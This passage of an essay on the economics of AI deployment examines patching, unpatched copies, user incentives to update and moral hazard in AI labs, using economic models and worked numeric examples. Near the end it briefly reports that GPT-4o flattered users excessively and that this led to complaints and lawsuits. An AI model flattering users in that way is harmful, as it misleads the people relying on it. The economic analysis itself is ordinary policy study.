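A one-year count that starts when the fix is released also leaves out exposure before and after that year. The 100 deployments without the fix add 36,500 deployment-days for each further year they stay in use. If the developer took 90 days to discover and correct the fault, the 1,000 deployments accumulated 90,000 deployment-days before the release, more than in the whole year after it. For a fault like that, faster detection could prevent more harm than better delivery.

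Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, use a similar measure in a mathematical model of attackers and defenders who both have access to a new AI model. Each time an attacker exploits a software flaw, the damage is

d(1 − c)

where d is the damage if nobody has the patch and c is the share of systems that have installed it. This share is zero until the vendor ships the patch and then rises at a steady rate, up to 100%. Adding up the damage from repeated attacks gives something close to residual exposure with a price attached. But because c can reach 100%, the formula has no equivalent of the 100 deployments that never get the fix.

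### When a small remainder does most of the harm

Some unpatched copies of an AI model are far more dangerous than others, as with unpatched computers. One downloaded copy may be on a student's laptop, while another serves thousands of customers through a hosting company. A third may belong to someone who kept it because of the fault.

Suppose each of the 40 downloaded copies does h times as much harm per day as any other deployment.

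| h | Share of remaining harm from the 40 copies | Share of the year's harm that the fix prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% |
| 16 | 80% | 50% |
| 100 | 96% | 16% |

The copies make up 4% of the deployments in every row. At h = 4 they cause half of the remaining harm. At h = 100 the fix prevents only about a sixth of the total harm, although it still reaches 900 of the 1,000 deployments.

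The value of h is unlikely to be high for a wrong answer about painkillers, unless the copies happen to have many more users than the hosted applications. It could plausibly be high for a fault that helps people make abusive images, because people who want the images will seek out the copies that can still produce them. The formula may not fit a fault that reveals dangerous technical knowledge. A person who needs the information only once can get it from any remaining copy, so halving the number of copies might prevent very little harm.

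### Selling first and fixing later

Economists studied the choice to release early and repair later well before AI companies faced it. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, model a software firm that decides when to release a product with bugs and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. Their main assumption is that a patch is a fixed cost. The vendor pays once to develop it, then pays effectively nothing to repair each additional copy.

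A patch that costs $100,000 to develop costs a vendor $100 per customer if it has 1,000 customers, and 10 cents if it has a million. A carmaker doesn't get this saving from a larger market because it has to repair every car in a recall. A software vendor can therefore gain by releasing a buggier product early and patching it later, when more people have bought it. In the model, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a comparable maker of physical goods does, but also invests more in support after release.

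An earlier draft, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), describes patching capability and early release as complements, because the more a firm invests in its ability to patch, the earlier it can enter the market. The draft also finds that when two firms compete, the firm with the product customers value more highly releases it earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, and makes up for them by spending more on patches.

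In the model, a monopolist releases software later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, even though it can patch after release. One likely reason is that customers gain from getting the product sooner and the monopolist can't charge them for all of that gain, so it has too little incentive to hurry.

How the vendor's best release date compares with society's depends on how much harm the bugs do and who suffers it. If many users never install the patch, or if a bug injures people who never bought the product, waiting becomes more valuable to society. The vendor's best date moves by the same amount only if the vendor pays for that harm. This model therefore explains well why cheap patches encourage earlier release, but it can't establish whether AI companies release too early.

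Early release also helps a vendor find faults. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, note that Mozilla was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day, and that some errors appear only on customers' machines and the vendor's testers cannot reproduce them. The need to find such faults is the best argument for OpenAI's iterative deployment, because no developer can anticipate everything that millions of people will ask a model.

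In August and Niculescu's model, though, more error reporting sometimes makes it better to release later. The vendor loses goodwill at a rate that depends on both the number of remaining bugs and the number of users. A bug fixed while the software has few users therefore loses the vendor less goodwill than one that remains when there are many. This favours a small initial release over an immediate launch to everyone.

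*Patching the Cloud*, an economic model of software as a service, finds that a vendor that hosts its software makes the most profit by releasing it earlier and with more defects than a vendor whose customers install the software, and by patching a smaller share of those defects. This is true even though the hosting vendor pays for more of the trouble that defects cause. Its product may still have fewer defects than would be efficient for society. But the result is a reason not to assume that an AI provider will be more careful just because it hosts the model.

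These results are theoretical, and the available empirical evidence tests only some of them. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors and found that competition affected how long vendors took to patch. This supports the view that vendors respond to market pressure in deciding how quickly to make a fix, but it does not test whether they release products earlier because they expect to patch them.

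### Why some users do not patch

In the models above, the vendor decides how much to repair. Another line of research starts with the users, who decide whether to install the repair. In a seminar paper, Tunca (2004) found that in equilibrium some users patch and others do not, and that those who do not make the network less secure for everyone.

A version of the model by August, Dao and Kim shows why. Users value the software differently, and those who value it more lose more in an attack. The chance of an attack rises with the share of users who have not patched, as with a worm that spreads between vulnerable computers. Patching costs every user the same amount, c.

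In the simplest case, the software is free, everyone uses it, and their valuations v are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a share u of users is unpatched, a user who does not patch expects to lose Ruv, where R measures how frequent and damaging attacks are. The user patches if this loss is greater than c. Those with the lowest valuations stay unpatched, so the user who is just indifferent has a valuation equal to u. This gives

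Ru² = c, so u = √(c/R)

If the cost of patching, c, is 4% of R, 20% of users stay unpatched. Reducing this share to 10% requires cutting c to a quarter of its value, because each person who patches makes the network safer and so weakens everyone else's reason to patch. Vaccination weakens other people's reason to get vaccinated in the same way.

An unpatched share of 20% is too high for society, because users who skip the patch ignore the risk they create for others. If everyone keeps using the software, the combined cost of patching and attacks is lowest when about 16% are unpatched. Patching everyone would raise that cost, because some users would spend more on patching than it would save.

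*Network Software Security and User Incentives* (August and Tunca, 2006) compares ways to narrow this difference. For software that people pay for, a rebate to users who patch works best when both the security risk and the cost of patching are high. When either is low, letting users decide for themselves works best. For free software, a tax on use is usually best, since it discourages people who get little from the program but put others at risk. Tunca's earlier paper found that making patches compulsory generally did not help.

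August, Dao and Kim propose charging users for the right to refuse patches, so that those who accept automatic updates typically pay less. In their model, this greatly reduces the number of unpatched users and raises the vendor's profit, but society can be worse off if the new prices drive away people who would have benefited from the software. An AI provider could similarly charge more for a pinned snapshot than for an alias.

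Free open-weight models are closer to the case where a tax on use works best, but it would be hard to collect because, as Casper and colleagues point out, there is generally no central way to monitor such models.

The incentive to adopt a fix can be even weaker for AI models. A worm can attack the computer of the person who failed to patch it, but when an app gives a wrong dose, it harms a child rather than the app's developer. Unless parents complain or sue, the developer might have almost no financial reason to adopt the fix, even if it would take only an afternoon.

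### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a simple formula for an AI laboratory that is choosing how to release a model. A private laboratory would maximise

U = π − χJ

where π is its profit, J is the total harm and χ (chi) is the share of the harm that it counts as its own cost. At χ = 1 it counts all the harm, and at χ = 0 it counts none.

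Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on tests that would find a fault before release. It could also release the model now and fix the fault later for $100,000, but the fault would do $10 million of harm, some before the fix came out and some on systems the fix didn't reach. For society, testing costs $2 million and fixing later costs $10.1 million. For a developer that bears 10% of the harm, fixing later costs only $1.1 million, so it would skip the tests. It would choose the tests only if it bore at least 19% of the harm. If it counted only the $100,000 fix, fixing later would look twenty times cheaper than testing.

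A developer can also make this mistake without any moral hazard if it cares about all the harm but assumes that everyone gets the fix within a day. In the example with 1,000 deployments, it would expect 1,000 deployment-days of exposure instead of 73,200. Making the developer pay for harm would give it a reason to measure uptake, but would not by itself correct the forecast.

Other economic models give similar results about incentives. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) considers firms that deploy AI systems that attackers might compromise. If a breach costs the firm L and costs outsiders another eL, the social loss is (1 + e)L. A firm that considers only L may deploy more AI than is best for society. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), firms decide how much to spend on checking AI agents' work. As the firms' liability for failures approaches zero, this spending falls towards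 the minimum feasible level.

A provider can have some reason to invest in safety even without liability. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider whose customers are competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give travellers bad legal advice. Bad advice damages the agencies' reputations, so they are willing to pay more for a safer model. The provider gets only part of the benefit through its fees, so it may invest too little. The agencies, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits, because each hopes to gain on its rivals.

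Tsoy's model covers everyday failures and leaves out catastrophic risks. It also depends on harm costing the customer money. If the people harmed never discover the cause, the agency loses nothing and has no reason to pay for a safer AI model. A legal minimum level of safety raises investment in the AI model, but a strict minimum also lowers profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

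Commey points out that private incentives can also make a laboratory too cautious with its weights. Keeping a model hosted protects subscription revenue, so a laboratory may refuse to publish weights that would have helped defenders. Another may publish weights too readily because doing so attracts users or undercuts a competitor, while the harm from misuse falls on strangers. Moral hazard therefore favours the release option whose downsides fall on other people, which is not always the riskier one.

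### How AI developers weigh later correction

The economic models rest on different assumptions about what AI developers take into account. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) assumes that a laboratory can choose between a cheap, reversible patch and a costly major release, and that either one moves its technology to a new level immediately, with no time needed for delivery. Landolt and colleagues assume that the laboratory weighs the welfare of defenders against the cost of delay, in which case its best policy is to give defenders the new model before the public gets it. Neither assumption is evidence of how real companies make decisions.

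OpenAI's public case for iterative deployment does not estimate the cost of correction, and the company kept the easily jailbroken March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 in service long after releasing a safer one. This conduct is consistent with ignoring residual exposure, but also with weighing the risk and deciding that customers' need for stability mattered more.

OpenAI was more careful with gpt-oss. It tested the model for misuse before publishing the weights, which suggests that it did not expect to be able to fix everything later. The tests are good evidence that the company distinguishes between hosted and downloadable models, but they don't show whether it considers less obvious gaps within its hosted service, such as pinned snapshots and fine-tunes. A record of a release decision that forecast how quickly a fix would spread on each route would be better evidence.

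### When later correction is cheap after all

Most people may use AI models through hosted defaults, such as a chatbot or an alias, where the provider can deliver a fix to everyone, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. If each of the 700 alias deployments in the example had 100 times as many users as any other deployment, and harm were proportional to the number of users, the fix would prevent more than 99% of the year's harm.

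No public figures show how accurate this is. If it is roughly right, later correction works well for accidental faults, including wrong doses and excessive flattery, because most of the people at risk would get the fix within a day and few would go looking for the old version. The provider should also care about releasing the fix even a few hours sooner, because the 700 alias deployments would account for about half of the remaining harm, even though each went only one day without the fix.

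The argument fails for faults that people seek out. Someone who wants help with a crime can switch from a corrected chatbot to an old copy, so the number of people who used the chatbot before the fix is a poor measure of the harm that remains.

A provider can also act before it corrects the weights. If it put an effective filter on every hosted route within a day, the residual exposure in the example would fall from 73,200 to 15,560 deployment-days, and nearly all of what remained would be on downloaded copies. Such a filter is a strong response to a narrow fault in a hosted model, such as a wrong dose of one medicine.

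Where a filter would not work, as with delusions that build up over a long conversation, the provider could withdraw the model instead. But in the example, 260 pinned applications and fine-tunes might then stop working, and some could be medical or emergency services. The outage would hurt the application developers and their users. Withdrawal is clearly worthwhile for a fault that endangers lives, but probably not for one that makes the model occasionally miscount the words in an essay.

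Many faults do little harm however long they last. If the fault in the example cost users one cent per deployment each day, leaving all 300 deployments outside the alias uncorrected for a year would cost about $1,100. If each deployment's developer had to spend $500 on testing and switching, adopting the fix would cost $150,000. The developers would be right to ignore the fix, and the provider would be right not to press them. If the fault instead cost users $100 per deployment each day, leaving it uncorrected for a year would cost almost $11 million.

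This defence is sound for awkward formatting, clumsy style and small losses of accuracy on unimportant tasks. But it depends on estimating the harm reasonably well, and developers can get that wrong. Flattery in a chatbot might have looked like a matter of style before users complained about GPT-4o and families began to sue. If a developer releases first because most faults are minor, people will sometimes have downloaded the model or built products on it before the developer learns that a fault was serious.
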